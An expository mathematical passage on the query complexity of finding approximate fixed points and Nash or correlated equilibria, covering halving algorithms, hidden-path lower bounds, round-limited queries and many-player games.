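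- The arrows at its corners are exactly the positive directions of axes 1 to t + 1.
- An odd number of its (t − 1)-dimensional faces are bad.

With this definition the parity argument works as before. Each slice is now a (d − 1)-dimensional grid.

### Adding up the slices

On a square grid of side n, the first slice has n points. The second cuts only the remaining half, so it has n/2. What is left is a square of side n/2, whose two slices have n/2 and n/4 points, and so on. The total is

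n + n/2 + n/2 + n/4 + n/4 + ... = 3n.

For n = 1000 this is about 3,000 queries on a grid of a million points.

In d dimensions, the algorithm cuts once along each axis and then starts again on a box with half the side. The first d slices have at most about

n^(d−1) · (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/2^(d−1)) < 2n^(d−1)

points in total. The slices of the smaller box are smaller by a factor of 2^(d−1), which is at least 2. The whole series therefore adds up to less than 4n^(d−1), and the very first slice already accounts for n^(d−1) of that. For d = 3 and n = 1000, the total is about 2.3 million, against a billion grid points. With rounding and the extra outer layer, Chen and Deng prove a bound of 7n^(d−1) queries for n > 48d. The computation between queries takes time of order d²(2n)^(d−1), so for fixed d it doesn't change the picture.

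### A path hidden in a lattice

To prove that no algorithm can do much better, Chen and Deng analyse a game of hide-and-seek in which Alex chooses a path in a d-dimensional lattice of side m and Bob knows only where it starts. The path moves from layer to layer in one direction along the last axis, and within each layer it follows the same rule in one dimension fewer.

Bob names lattice points one at a time. If a point is not on the path, Alex tells him so. If it is, Alex reveals the path from its start to the point just after the one Bob named. Bob wins when he names the end of the path. Chen and Deng prove that when m is at least 12d, no strategy guarantees Bob a win within (m/256)^(d−1) questions.

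The proof replaces Alex with a cheating player, Alice, who invents the path as the game goes on. She keeps the tip of the path in one layer and answers questions about that layer using her strategy for d − 1 dimensions. If Bob asks about a point in a layer the path has not reached, she says it is not on the path. Once Bob has asked roughly (1/16)(m/256)^(d−2) questions in the current layer, she moves the path on to a later layer that he has asked little about.

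Bob's questions use up fewer than m/8 layers in this way, so Alice never runs out of layers. After his last question, at least m^d/8 lattice points could still be the end of the path. The exponent is d − 1 because there are of order m layers, and Bob needs of order m^(d−2) questions to use up each one.

Chen and Deng then turn each path into a direction-preserving map on a grid of side n = 4m + 1. Its only zero is at the end of the path, and Bob can work out any arrow by asking at most two questions. An algorithm that always found the zero quickly would therefore win the game for Bob. This gives a lower bound of

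½ · ((n − 1)/1024)^(d−1),

with the fraction in brackets rounded down. Finally, they interpolate between the grid points to get a Lipschitz map of the cube. One value of that map depends on up to 2^d arrows, which weakens the bound by another factor that depends only on d.

### Where the theorem does not apply

The condition m ≥ 12d in the game means that the side of the grid must exceed 48d. For maps of the cube, the theorem requires 1/ε > 4d and M/ε > 192d³. If ε is fixed at 0.01 as the dimension grows, the first condition fails once d reaches 25. The second requires M > 1,920 at d = 10, whereas a map with L = 2 has M of at most 3.

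Even where both conditions hold, the explicit lower bound can be trivial. For d = 2 it is positive only once M/ε reaches about 164,000, so it does not prove that the problem with L/ε = 1000 needs a thousand queries. The theorem describes how the number of queries grows as ε tends to 0 with d fixed. It does not cover constant accuracy in growing dimension. For that case, *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* relies on the 1989 work, which embeds a path in many dimensions.

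### Random choices do not help much

Alice's strategy works only against deterministic algorithms. In *Paths Beyond Local Search*, Chen and Teng (2007) proved a similar bound for randomized ones. On a grid of side n, the expected number of queries is at least (n/c^d)^(d−1) for some constant c, once n is large enough. For fixed d this is of order n^(d−1), though the factor c^d makes the bound weak in high dimensions.

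Chen and Teng build their hard instances from a random string of numbers between 1 and n in which no block of d − 1 consecutive numbers occurs twice. The algorithm is given the first block and has to find the last. Each query to the string names a block and returns whether it occurs in the string and, if so, which numbers come just before and after it. There are n^(d−1) possible blocks, and they show that the expected number of these queries is also of this order. They then convert the string into a path through the d-dimensional grid, and the path into a grid of arrows.

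Randomness helps a great deal in local search, so it was not obvious that it would help so little in finding fixed points. In local search, each grid point has a numerical value, and the task is to find a point whose value is at least as high as those of its neighbours. Deterministic algorithms again need order n^(d−1) queries, but in 1983 David Aldous gave a randomized algorithm that needs only about √d · n^(d/2). It queries that many random points, picks the highest-valued one, and climbs from there. For d = 5 and n = 1000, this takes about 70 million queries instead of the order of 10^12.

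Aldous's method works because values rise along a climbing path. If the path is long, some of the random points probably lie on it, and the highest of them is the closest to the end. A path to a fixed point has no such measure of progress. A random point on it may be close to the end or far from it, and a walk that starts from an arbitrary point may even enter a cycle.

For quantum algorithms, Chen and Deng cite a lower bound of order n^((d−1)/2) and an upper bound of order n^(d/2), which differ by a factor of order √n.

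### Queries in simultaneous rounds

If each query takes a long time but many can run in parallel, the number of rounds may matter more than the total number of queries. Kuhn's walk parallelizes poorly because each step depends on the label found in the previous one. The halving algorithm can query a whole slice at once, so it needs only about d·log₂ n rounds, or about 30 for d = 3 and n = 1000.

With fewer rounds, the total rises. *The Query Complexity of Local Search and Brouwer in Rounds* shows that, for constant L > 1, constant d of at least 2 and a constant number k of rounds, the number of queries is of order (1/ε) to the power

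(d^(k+1) − d^k) / (d^k − 1).

For k = 1 the exponent is (d² − d)/(d − 1) = d, so an algorithm that must make all its queries at once can do no better than querying the whole grid, up to a constant factor. The exponent also equals (d − 1)(1 + 1/(d^k − 1)), so it tends to d − 1 as k grows. As d tends to 1, it tends to 1/k, which matches the bound for an interval. The table leaves out constant factors and takes 1/ε = 1000.

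| Rounds | Exponent, d = 2 | Queries, d = 2 | Exponent, d = 3 | Queries, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,000,000 | 3 | 1 billion |
| 2 | 4/3 | 10,000 | 9/4 | 5.6 million |
| 3 | 8/7 | 2,700 | 27/13 | 1.7 million |
| No limit | 1 | 1,000 | 2 | 1 million |

Most of the reduction in queries comes from the second round. On a two-dimensional grid of side 1000, the algorithm uses the first round to divide the grid into 100 squares of side 100 and query all their boundaries, which takes about 20,000 queries. By the parity argument, at least one square has an odd number of bad edges on its boundary. In the second round, the algorithm queries all 10,000 points of that square. Larger squares would mean fewer queries in the first round and more in the second, and the optimal side length balances the two.

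The matching lower bound also holds for randomized algorithms. The proof places the solution at the end of a random staircase with one more corner for each round, and shows that an algorithm typically locates only one more corner per round.

### Finding a root of a general function

A fixed point of F is a root of F(x) − x, so any method for finding roots also finds fixed points. The reverse does not hold, and for general functions, finding a root requires searching the whole grid. Suppose g maps the cube to vectors with d coordinates, has Lipschitz constant L and has a root. We want a point where no coordinate of g exceeds ε in absolute value. For any point z, we can let every coordinate of g(x) be the smaller of 2ε and L‖x − z‖. The only root is then z, and every query outside a cube of side 4ε/L around z returns 2ε in each coordinate.

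An adversary can therefore keep giving this answer as long as one of these small cubes contains no query. About (L/4ε)^d such cubes fit side by side in the domain. For L/ε = 1000, this means about 250 queries in one dimension and about 62,500 in two. In one dimension, bisection finds an approximate fixed point in about ten queries.

The displacement of a map from the cube to itself cannot look like this g, because at the corner where every coordinate is 1, a displacement of 2ε in each coordinate would take the point out of the cube. F(x) − x must therefore change direction between opposite sides of the cube, which allows the parity count to locate a zero from boundary values alone. For a general function, the boundary values may give no information about where a root is. Similarly, the values at other grid points may not indicate where the global maximum is. Chen and Teng note that finding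 this maximum takes order n^d queries even with randomization, compared with n^(d−1) for a fixed point and about n^(d/2) for a local maximum.

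## Why the number of queries grows exponentially with the dimension

The 1989 lower bound covers the case where the accuracy is fixed and the dimension d grows, which Chen and Deng's bound does not. As *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* restates it, there is a constant ε such that every algorithm with black-box access needs 2^Ω(d) queries to find a weak ε-approximate fixed point of a 2-Lipschitz map of the cube, in the maximum norm. Here 2^Ω(d) means at least 2^(cd) for some constant c > 0, once d is large enough. With the accuracy and the Lipschitz constant unchanged, adding a fixed number of coordinates doubles the bound.

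The constant ε has to be small. For ε = 1/2 the problem needs no queries, because no map of the cube to itself moves the centre by more than 1/2 in any coordinate.

### Hiding a path in the cube

Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved the bound in *Exponential lower bounds for finding Brouwer fixed points* by building a map whose only approximate fixed points lie at the end of a hidden path. *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (Rubinstein, 2016) gives an explicit version of their construction.

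We cut [0,1]^d into subcubes of side 1/4 and call the direction of the last coordinate "up". The path lies in the second layer from the bottom and uses only subcubes that do not touch the sides of the cube. This leaves two positions along each of the other d − 1 axes, so there are 2^(d−1) available subcubes, and we label each one with a string of d − 1 bits. For d = 3, they are the four middle subcubes of a 4 × 4 layer. For d = 101, there are about 10^30 of them. Each step of the path goes to a subcube that shares a face with the current one, so one bit of the label changes. The path never visits a subcube twice.

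In most of this layer, F pushes points straight up by a small constant distance a. Around the path there is a tube in which the push changes direction. On the face where the path passes from one subcube to the next, the direction depends on the distance from the centre of the face:

| Distance from the centre of the face | Direction of the push |
|---|---|
| 0 | forward along the path |
| 1/32 | towards the centre |
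| 1/16 | backward along the path |
| 1/8 (the edge of the face) | up |

At distances in between, F interpolates between the two nearest rows. Consecutive rows act on different coordinates, so their pushes cannot cancel and create an unwanted fixed point. Halfway between the first two rows, for example, a point still moves forward by a/2. Without the backward row, F would interpolate between "up" and "towards the centre", which cancel directly above the centre, where "towards the centre" means down. Inside a subcube on the path, F interpolates between the entrance face and the exit face, again without cancellation.

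The last subcube has an entrance but no exit. On the face opposite the entrance, F pushes every point up. F pushes the point 1/32 above the centre of the entrance face straight down, so the two pushes cancel at a fixed point halfway between it and the point opposite.

The table needs its middle rows even though forward and up already act on different coordinates. With only those two directions, nothing would cancel in the last subcube, and the fixed point that Brouwer's theorem guarantees would have to lie somewhere else. In the plane, the four rows make the direction of the push turn through a full circle as we cross the tube. A closed curve around the end of the path crosses the tube once, so F(x) − x has a nonzero winding number along the curve, which must therefore enclose a fixed point.

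In the rest of the cube, F is the same for every path. It moves points up if they are below the layer, or in the layer but near the sides of the cube. Points at the top of the cube cannot move up, so F moves them sideways until they are above the first subcube of the path, and then down into it. From there, F moves points along the path to its end.

The distances in the construction do not depend on the dimension d. In the maximum norm, every point on the edge of a face is exactly 1/8 from the centre, however many dimensions the face has, so there is always room for the four layers of the tube. The Lipschitz constant and the smallest residual outside the last subcube do not depend on d either.

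To compute F(x) for a point x in one of the 2^(d−1) subcubes, we only need to know whether the path visits that subcube and, if so, which subcubes come just before and just after it. One query to F therefore reveals no more than the answer to one question about one vertex of a hypercube. A point with a small residual, on the other hand, reveals the end of the path. An algorithm that finds such a point with T queries can therefore find the end of a hidden path with at most T questions. (The same embedding, with a circuit in place of the oracle, also serves to prove PPAD-hardness.)

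### A random path on the hypercube

An algorithm can look for the end of the path by following it from the start, which takes one query per step, or by guessing vertices further along. To make both methods require many queries, we need a long path whose vertices are spread so thinly that a guess is unlikely to hit one.

Hart and Nisan (2013), in *The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria*, used a random walk for this purpose. They were studying games in which players can coordinate through a shared random signal, and proved that even randomized algorithms have an exponential cost if the equilibrium must be exact. Babichenko (2018), in *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria*, adapted their argument to fixed points. The walk starts at a known vertex of the hypercube and flips one random bit at each step, for 2^(d/3) steps. (Here the hypercube has dimension d. The difference of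 one from the version above changes the bound only by a constant factor.)

The path inside F must not visit any vertex more than once, but a random walk almost certainly does, because it often undoes its last step. Whenever the walk returns to a vertex, Babichenko removes the loop by deleting everything since the earlier visit.

The proof depends on how quickly the walk's position becomes random, which takes on the order of d log d steps. After d² steps, no vertex has a probability of more than about 2/2^d. The factor 2 appears because the walk can be at only half of the vertices after any given number of steps, and which half depends on whether that number is even or odd.

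It follows that long loops are unlikely. There are at most 2^(2d/3) pairs of steps, so the probability that the walk returns to any vertex after more than d² steps is at most

2^(2d/3) · 2/2^d = 2/2^(d/3).

If there are no such loops, every d⁴ steps of the walk leave at least d² vertices on the path.

Now suppose that after each question we show the algorithm the next d⁴ steps of the walk for free. This can only help it. To get further ahead, it has to name a vertex that the walk will reach later. There are at most 2^(d/3) later steps, and each hits the named vertex with probability at most about 2/2^d. The free steps use up the whole walk after 2^(d/3)/d⁴ questions, and the probability that any of these questions hits a later vertex is at most

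(2^(d/3)/d⁴) · 2^(d/3) · 2/2^d = 2/(d⁴ · 2^(d/3)),

which is less than 1/2^(d/3). Adding the probability of a long loop, we find that an algorithm with 2^(d/3)/d⁴ questions finds the end with probability at most 3/2^(d/3). This holds for every deterministic algorithm, on average over the random path. A randomized algorithm is a random choice among deterministic ones, so it can't do better.

The length 2^(d/3) is a compromise. A longer walk takes longer to follow but is easier to hit by guessing, and after about 2^(d/2) steps it would start returning to vertices it had visited long before.

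The bound 2^(d/3)/d⁴ exceeds 1 only when d is at least 75, so it gives no information about problems with ten or twenty variables, where the bounds for fixed dimension are more useful. It is about 100 for d = 100, 73 billion for d = 200 and 10^20 for d = 300.

### Lipschitz constant 79 and residual 1/88

Babichenko combines the argument with the 1989 embedding to prove a bound for fixed points. For maps with Lipschitz constant 79 in the maximum norm, a randomized algorithm needs 2^Ω(d) queries to find a point with residual at most 1/88, even if it only has to succeed with exponentially small probability. He uses subcubes of side 1/6 and chooses the constants 79 and 1/88 to satisfy the inequalities in the 1989 construction.

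We can trade one of these numbers for the other by scaling down the displacement, as before. If F is one of the hard maps, let

G(x) = x + (F(x) − x)/78.

The Lipschitz constant of G is at most 77/78 + 79/78 = 2, and a point where G has residual at most 1/6864 is as hard to find as one where F has residual at most 1/88. Dividing by a number larger than 78 brings the Lipschitz constant as close to 1 as we like, but ε must then be smaller. The constant stays above 1, so the argument does not cover contractions.

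The 1989 paper left open whether a more powerful kind of query would help, in which the algorithm chooses a probability distribution over the cube and receives the average of F over it. If the answers are exact, one query can reveal the values of F at many points. Suppose we know that a coordinate of F is 0 or 1 at each of three points, and we ask for the average with weights 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. An answer of 5/7 means that the coordinate is 1 at the first and third points and 0 at the second. Similar weights reveal the values of F on any finite grid, provided that those values are fractions with a bounded denominator.

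Babichenko therefore assumes that each coordinate of the answer may be wrong by up to some η. An algorithm with ordinary queries can then produce a valid answer, with high probability, by averaging the values of F at about d/η² random points drawn from the distribution. For d = 100 and η = 0.01, this takes a million ordinary queries. An algorithm that makes T of the new queries can thus be simulated with about Td/η² ordinary queries, so T must be at least η² · 2^Ω(d). This bound is still exponential in d if η shrinks exponentially, provided it shrinks slowly enough. Because the simulation draws random points, the argument needs a lower bound for randomized algorithms, and the 1989 result covers only deterministic ones.

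### Spreading the path over many coordinates

The 1989 map moves most points in only one of their d coordinates. A move of size a in one coordinate has length a/√d in the averaged norm, so for large d almost every point has a very small residual. To prove a lower bound in this norm, we need a map that moves points in a constant fraction of their coordinates.

Rubinstein's paper on two-player games achieves this with an error-correcting code, which replaces each string of b bits with a code word of m bits. The code words of any two different strings differ in at least a constant fraction of their positions, say 10%. Repeating each bit several times would not be enough, because two strings that differ in one bit would still differ in only 1/b of the positions.

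The map now has 4m coordinates, in four blocks. The first block holds the code word of the current vertex and the second that of the next vertex. The third holds a single bit, written m times, and the fourth replaces the single "up" coordinate. If E(u) and E(v) are the code words of a vertex u and its successor v, the path from u to v follows four straight segments:

| | First block | Second block | Third block |
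|---|---|---|---|
| Start | E(u) | E(u) | all 0 |
| After segment 1 | E(u) | E(v) | all 0 |
| After segment 2 | E(u) | E(v) | all 1 |
| After segment 3 | E(v) | E(v) | all 1 |
| After segment 4 | E(v) | E(v) | all 0 |

Each segment changes a constant fraction of the coordinates, so a push along it has constant length in the averaged norm. Non-consecutive segments stay a constant distance apart, which leaves room for a tube with the same four layers as before. Where two segments meet, the tube cuts across the corner.

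A query still reveals only a local piece of the path. Near a segment, two of the first three blocks are almost constant. We can decode them, query the successor or predecessor of the vertex they encode, and compute the segment's endpoints. If a point is too far from every code word to decode, it is also far from the path, and F applies the default push, which does not depend on the path.

Good codes exist with m proportional to b. The hidden path gives a lower bound exponential in b, and the map has dimension d = 4m, so the bound is also exponential in d. If m had to grow like b², the bound would be only 2^Ω(√d).

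Rubinstein concludes that, for some constant ε, all algorithms, including randomized ones, need 2^Ω(d) queries to find a point with averaged Euclidean residual at most ε. The bound holds even for maps with Lipschitz constant at most 1/ε in the same norm. On the unit cube, the averaged residual at x is below ε if F moves a fraction ε²/2 of the coordinates of x by up to 1 and the rest by at most ε/2. Finding such a point, which F leaves nearly unchanged on most coordinates, therefore also takes 2^Ω(d) queries.

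### The matching upper bound and the choice of norm

An exponential number of queries is also enough. The grid search needs a step of 2ε/M, where M is the Lipschitz constant of the displacement. This step does not depend on d if L and ε are constants. For L = 79 and ε = 1/88, M is at most 80, so a step of 1/3520 is enough. The grid then has about 3520^d points, or roughly 2^(11.8d), whereas Babichenko's lower bound is roughly 2^(d/3). The number of queries needed is therefore exponential in d, not in √d or d², but the constant in the exponent could be anywhere between 1/3 and 11.8.

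The problem remains hard even on a coarse grid. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* gives each grid point d signs, one for each coordinate, which record whether F raises that coordinate. The task is to find neighbouring grid points among which both signs appear in every coordinate. Suppose F is 2-Lipschitz and the grid step is ε/3. If F does not raise coordinate i at one of these points, it raises that coordinate by at most 2ε/3 + ε/3 = ε at the others, and the same holds for lowering it. Each of the points therefore has residual at most ε. Since solving the discrete problem gives an approximate fixed point, it also takes 2^Ω(d) queries, although the grid has only about 3/ε + 1 points along each side.

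The paper uses this bound to study min-max problems, where some variables minimize a smooth function while the others maximize it. For minimization alone, about 1/ε² gradient queries are enough to find a point where, to first order, no small change helps much. The min-max version requires a number of queries exponential in a power of d if ε shrinks like a suitable power of 1/d. The question is still open for constant ε.

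The choice of norm determines both which points count as solutions and which maps the algorithm may face. The averaged norm in Rubinstein's theorem gives algorithms an easier condition to meet than the maximum norm in Babichenko's. But Rubinstein's maps have a Lipschitz constant L that does not grow with d in the Euclidean norm, and it can be up to √d times as large in the maximum norm, so neither theorem implies the other.

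In the ordinary Euclidean norm, Rubinstein's bound applies even to algorithms whose permitted residual grows like √d. The grid method also works with a constant step in the averaged norm, but a constant Euclidean residual requires a step that shrinks like 1/√d. The number of grid points then rises to 2^O(d log d), which no longer matches the lower bound.

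## Why more players in a game cost exponentially more queries

The exponential bound for maps with many coordinates also applies to games with many players, because each coordinate of a map can become a pair of players. Babichenko uses this to build games in which an approximate equilibrium gives an approximate fixed point. A payoff query specifies one action for each player and returns every player's payoff, which lies between 0 and 1. The bound describes how the number of payoff queries an algorithm needs grows with the number of players n.

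### One pair of players for each coordinate

Let F map the cube [0,1]^d to itself with Lipschitz constant L in the maximum norm. The game has two groups of d players, and each player chooses one of the k + 1 grid values 0, 1/k, 2/k, ..., 1. If the first group chooses the vector a and the second chooses b, the payoffs are

- −(a_i − b_i)² for player i of the first group,
- −(b_i − F_i(a))² for player i of the second group.

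Adding 1 to every payoff puts them all between 0 and 1 without changing any incentive. The first group wants to match b, and the second wants to match F(a). If every player matched their target exactly, a would equal F(a). In a 2012 blog post, Eran Shmaya described this game as a way to derive Brouwer's theorem from Nash's.

Exact success is usually impossible on a grid, and the players may randomize. Suppose b_i is random with mean μ. The expected payoff from choosing a_i is then

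−(a_i − μ)² − Var(b_i).

Player i has no influence on the variance, so only the distance from a_i to μ matters. The nearest grid value is at most 1/(2k) from μ, which gives a loss of at most 1/(4k²). Every grid value except the two surrounding μ is at least 1/k away, which gives a loss of at least 1/k². In an ε-well-supported equilibrium with ε below 3/(4k²), player i therefore uses only those two values.

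For example, let k = 10 and μ = 0.53. The loss is 0.0009 for choosing 0.5, 0.0049 for choosing 0.6 and 0.0169 for choosing 0.4. Choosing 0.4 is 0.016 worse than choosing 0.5, which is more than the permitted 0.0075.

The same argument applies to the second group, with F_i(a) in place of b_i. Now let c_i be the midpoint of the two grid values around the mean of b_i, and e_i the midpoint of the two around the mean of F_i(a). Three estimates connect c to F(c):

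- The mean of b_i is within 1/(2k) of both c_i and e_i.
- The mean of F_i(a) is within 1/(2k) of e_i.
- Every vector a that the first group might play is within 1/(2k) of c in each coordinate, so F_i(a) is within L/(2k) of F_i(c).

Adding these up gives

|c_i − F_i(c)| ≤ (L + 3)/(2k).

To get a residual of at most ρ, we need k ≥ (L + 3)/(2ρ). Babichenko's hard maps have L = 79 and ρ = 1/88, so we take k = 82 · 88/2 = 3608. Each player then has 3609 actions, and ε = 5 × 10^-8 is just small enough.

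Answering one payoff query takes only one value of the map, F(a). An algorithm that finds the equilibrium with T payoff queries therefore finds an approximate fixed point with T queries to F. The hidden-path bound of 2^(d/3)/d⁴ queries applies, and since n = 2d, it becomes

16 · 2^(n/6)/n⁴.

A randomized algorithm with this many queries succeeds with probability at most 3/2^(n/6) on some game.

### Two actions per player

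Babichenko also proves an exponential bound for games with two actions per player. He replaces each player of the first game with k − 1 players, one at each grid value strictly between 0 and 1. The player at j/k points either left, to (j − 1)/k, or right, to (j + 1)/k. Together they produce a number, the midpoint between the first two neighbours who point at each other. Such a pair always exists because two dummies at 0 and 1 always point inwards.

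The payoffs are as before, except that these numbers replace a_i and b_i as the targets. If a player's target has mean μ, pointing left earns (4/k)(j/k − μ) more than pointing right. In a 1/k²-well-supported equilibrium, everyone more than 1/(4k) to the left of μ must therefore point right, and everyone more than 1/(4k) to the right must point left. At most one player is free to point either way, so the number the players produce is within 1/k of μ.

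The rounding is slightly coarser than before, and k must be at least (L + 5)/(2ρ) = 3696. Each coordinate of the map now takes 2 · 3695 = 7390 players. With d = n/7390, the bound becomes 7390⁴ · 2^(n/22170)/n⁴.

| Players | Queries needed, 3609 actions each | Queries needed, 2 actions each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | no information | no information |
| 200 | about 100 | no information |
| 600 | about 10^20 | no information |
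| 1 million | more than 10^50,000 | about 110,000 |
| 2 million | more than 10^100,000 | about 3 × 10^17 |

The bound shows that the worst-case number of queries grows exponentially in the number of players, n. With two actions per player, however, it exceeds one query only from about 554,000 players, so it is not evidence that a game with a hundred or a thousand players is hard. Babichenko calls the constants poor and leaves improving them as an open problem. Querying every action profile in a two-action game takes 2^n queries, or about a billion for 30 players.

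The required accuracy is also extreme, since ε is about one 14-millionth of the payoff range. By contrast, finding a 1/2-Nash equilibrium of a two-action game takes no queries. If every player chooses an action by tossing a fair coin, each player's expected payoff is the average of their two actions' payoffs, which is at most 1/2 below the higher one.

### Allowing small mistakes

In an ordinary ε-Nash equilibrium, players may put a small probability on bad actions, so the argument above no longer works directly. These small probabilities add up across players. If each of 999 opponents plays a bad action with probability 0.001, at least one of them does about 63% of the time, and a player's payoff may depend on whether anyone does.

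Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou had shown how to turn a sufficiently accurate approximate Nash equilibrium into a well-supported one. Babichenko's version starts from an ε²/(16n)-Nash equilibrium. Each player puts at most ε/(4n) of probability on actions that fall short of the best reply by more than ε/4, because otherwise the player's average loss would exceed ε²/(16n). When every player moves this probability to a good action, the others' moves together change each player's expected payoff from any action by less than ε/4, so the result is an ε-well-supported equilibrium.

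This implies an exponential bound for ε-Nash equilibria, but only when ε shrinks like 1/n. To get the bound for ε equal to exactly 1/n, we can add players whose actions affect nobody. With Babichenko's constants, this takes about 3 × 10^15 added players for each original one.

In *Well-Supported versus Approximate Nash Equilibria*, Chen, Cheng and Tang (2015) removed the dependence on n by changing the game instead of repairing the equilibrium. They replaced each player with a group that acts by majority vote. Each member's payoff comes from playing their own action against the majority actions of the other groups, so members of the same group do not affect one another's payoffs.

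Suppose one of two actions is at least 4ε worse than the other. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, each member of the group plays the worse action with probability at most 1/4. If the group has 8 ln(n/ε) members, rounded up to a multiple of 8, the majority chooses the worse action with probability at most ε/n. Deleting every majority action whose probability is ε/n or less leaves an 8ε-well-supported equilibrium of the original game. For n = 1000 and ε = 0.01, each group has 96 members.

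A payoff query to the enlarged game takes 2n queries to the original one, a negligible factor next to an exponential bound. The groups weaken the bound more, because they raise the number of players to the order of n log n. If N is the number of players in the enlarged game, the lower bound is therefore 2^Ω(N/log N) for a constant ε.

Rubinstein closed the remaining gap by proving that 2^Ω(n) queries are necessary for constant ε. He combined the two-group game with his map whose approximate fixed points are hard to find even in the averaged norm. Mistakes by a few players spoil only a few coordinates, so the averaged residual stays small and the proof does not require majority votes.

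His bound also covers profiles in which a small constant fraction δ of the players can be arbitrarily far from their best replies, as long as everyone else is within ε. In the two-action version, about k players represent each coordinate of each vector, so the fraction δ of players who are far from their best replies can spoil a fraction of about 2δk of the coordinates. The theorem therefore requires δ to be much smaller than 1/k, and does not show that it is hard to find a profile in which, say, 90% of the players are within ε of their best replies.

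### The size of the game

The payoff table of a game with n players and two actions each has n · 2^n entries, or about 10^32 when n = 100. An exponential number of queries is therefore at most a fixed power of the table's size. The lower bound rules out algorithms that read only a tiny part of the table, but an algorithm that reads all of it might still run in time polynomial in the table's size.

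Babichenko lists the existence of such an algorithm for ε-Nash equilibria as an open problem. He cites a method that runs in only slightly more than polynomial time, of the form N^(log log log N) for a table of size N. But for games with a fixed number of players and a growing number of actions, *Breaking the One-Player Extension Barrier* (2026) cites a hardness result by Deng, Li, Wang and Zhang. They show that, if End-of-Line takes exponential time, then for every fixed ε below 1 there is a constant number of players for which the problem takes more than polynomial time in the size of the table.

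Many large games have a much shorter description than their payoff table. Suppose 1000 players each have two actions, and each player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of three neighbours. Sixteen numbers describe each player's payoffs, so 16,000 numbers and a list of each player's neighbours describe the whole game. The payoff table has 1000 · 2^1000 entries.

Goldberg and Aaron Roth proved in 2014 that an approximate well-supported equilibrium of such games can be found with a number of queries polynomial in n, the number of actions and the length of the description. This is possible by a halving argument, which starts with at most 2^p candidate games if the description is p bits long.

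1. For each action profile and each player, take the median of the payoffs in the remaining candidates. These medians define a new game.
2. Compute an equilibrium of this game by brute force, which takes no queries.
3. Draw random action profiles from the equilibrium, let each player in turn try each action, and query the resulting profiles.
4. If an answer differs from the median, discard every candidate that disagrees with the answer, which removes at least half of them, and start again.
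5. If all the answers match, stop.

The fourth step can happen at most p times. When all answers match, the sampled payoffs of the true game agree with those of the median game. With enough samples, the equilibrium of the median game is therefore very likely to be an approximate equilibrium of the true game.

Even with few queries, computing the medians and the equilibrium can take exponential time. *Computational Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Large Games* (2014) uses Babichenko's reduction to show that the problem is PPAD-hard for games given by a circuit. Goldberg and Roth's result also implies that the games used to prove the exponential query bound cannot all have short descriptions. Those games encode random paths with up to 2^(d/3) vertices, which generally take exponentially many bits to write down.

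Other restrictions on payoffs also reduce the number of queries needed. In an anonymous game, a player's payoff depends on how many others choose each action but not on who they are. *Lower Bounds for the Query Complexity of Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* (2021) cites an algorithm by Goldberg and Stefano Turchetta that needs only on the order of n log n queries for such games. If any one player's switch changes another's payoff by at most λ, the algorithm finds a profile in which no player randomizes and none can gain more than 3λ by switching actions. In two-action games with λ = 1/n, anonymous or not, O(log n) queries are enough to find a 1/8-Nash equilibrium.

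### Correlated equilibrium is much easier

A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over action profiles. If a mediator draws a profile from this distribution and privately tells each player which action to take, no player can gain on average by disobeying. In an ε-correlated equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε on average. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the recommendations are independent.

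Randomized algorithms find ε-correlated equilibria quickly by simulating players who adjust their play to reduce regret. After each round, every player calculates how much more they would have earned by replacing one action with another in every past round. This is their regret for that replacement, and they shift probability towards the replacements with positive regret. Once all average regrets are at most ε, the uniform distribution over the profiles played so far is an ε-correlated equilibrium.

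Hart and Nisan cite a version that, with m actions per player, succeeds with probability at least 1/2 after 16 ln(2nm)/ε² rounds. Each round takes at most nm queries. If we restart after every failure, the expected total is at most

32nm · ln(2nm)/ε².

For 100 players with two actions and ε = 0.1, this is about 3.8 million queries, although the game has about 10^30 action profiles.

The recorded history need not give a Nash equilibrium, because the players' actions in it can depend on each other. Two drivers who take turns at a crossing produce "go, wait" and "wait, go" equally often. If each driver instead tossed a separate fair coin to decide, both would go at once a quarter of the time.

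Finding a correlated equilibrium quickly depends on both randomness and approximation. Babichenko and Barman (2013), in *Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibrium*, proved that deterministic algorithms need exponentially many queries to find an exact one. Hart and Nisan counted the queries plus the number of profiles in the answer, and proved that this total is exponential for deterministic algorithms even when the equilibrium is approximate, and for randomized algorithms when it is exact.

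The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear inequalities in the probabilities of the profiles, but linearity alone doesn't explain the easy case. Hart and Nisan give a linear problem with 2^n unknowns and two constraints that takes on the order of 2^n queries even to solve approximately. One unknown has coefficient 1 and all others have −3, so the solution must put most of its weight on the one with coefficient 1, and the algorithm has to find it. They leave open why the special structure of correlated equilibrium helps only randomized approximation.

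Exact Nash equilibria are hard for a simpler reason, which is that even verifying one can take exponentially many queries. Suppose the players form n/2 pairs and each pair plays matching pennies. In the only equilibrium, everyone tosses a fair coin. Verifying it exactly would require querying essentially all 2^n profiles, because changing one payoff in one profile could mean it is no longer an equilibrium. By contrast, random sampling can verify an approximate Nash equilibrium with polynomially many queries. The bounds of Babichenko, Chen, Cheng and Tang, and Rubinstein therefore show that finding an approximate equilibrium is hard even though checking one is easy.

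The gap in query complexity between correlated and Nash equilibria widens when the oracle returns expected payoffs under mixed strategies. A deterministic algorithm can then compute an exact correlated equilibrium with polynomially many queries, but for approximate well-supported Nash equilibria, Babichenko's bound remains exponential even if the answers are accurate to within an exponentially small error. *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) notes that many succinct games also have polynomial-time algorithms for correlated equilibrium.

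### What this implies for learning

Economists often justify Nash equilibrium as the outcome of repeated play, in which people adjust their behaviour until nobody wants to change. The query bounds limit how fast this can happen. Babichenko considers any rule for repeated play in which at most k new payoff queries per round determine everyone's next move. Such a rule uses at most kT queries in T rounds. Since finding an approximate equilibrium of an n-player game takes 2^Ω(n) queries in the worst case, the rule must take at least 2^Ω(n)/k rounds to reach one in some games.

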